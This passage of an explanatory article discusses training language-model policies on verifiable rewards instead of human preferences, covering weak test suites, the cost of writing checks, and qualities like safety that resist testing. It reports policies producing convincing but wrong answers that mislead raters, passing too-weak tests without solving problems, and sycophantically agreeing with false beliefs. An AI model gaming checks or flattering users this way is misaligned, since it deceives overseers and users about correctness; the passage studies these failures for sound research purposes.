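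### Replacing preferences with verifiable rewards

With a verifiable reward, no rater judges each answer, so a policy can't earn the reward by sounding convincing. Wen and colleagues also trained policies directly on correctness, using the answer key or the full set of tests. Correctness improved, and the remaining wrong answers misled people far less often.

In their main programming experiment, the check was too weak. Passing two tests is a verifiable reward, yet it produced wrong programs that looked right. A program that fails on a random 5% of inputs will pass two random tests 90% of the time, but it will pass 34, the average number for these problems, only 17% of the time. Shapira and colleagues make the same distinction in general terms. A preference-based reward that favours agreement with false beliefs may accurately reflect its raters' preferences, but the same bias in a verifiable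 reward means someone specified the check badly.

The main human effort therefore moves from labelling responses to writing and maintaining good checks. People wrote the 34 tests per problem, without a time limit. A developer can use these tests on any number of new responses, and they don't go out of date when the policy's style changes. Developers may still need to add tests if a stronger policy finds a way to pass without solving the problem.

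Developers can sometimes get some of this benefit without a formal check. In Chandna and colleagues' rerun, accuracy rose to 72% once the policy and the reward model both had access to the story, even though the reward model was still trained on ordinary Chatbot Arena votes. It is worth making sure the judge has the evidence it needs before replacing human preferences.

Many qualities of a response can't be tested with a written check. A survey by Liu and colleagues lists safety, politeness, tone and creativity among the properties for which a single correct response is hard to specify.

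Acceptable risk is a harder case because part of it looks checkable. A program can confirm that an assistant calculated a dose correctly, but not whether the assistant should tell a stranger that dose when the stranger may have left out a medical condition. That depends on how many people the answer would help and how much harm to the others is tolerable. Deciding how much an assistant should agree with users raises the same difficulty. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), its first post on the failed update, OpenAI noted that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that no single default personality could suit them all.
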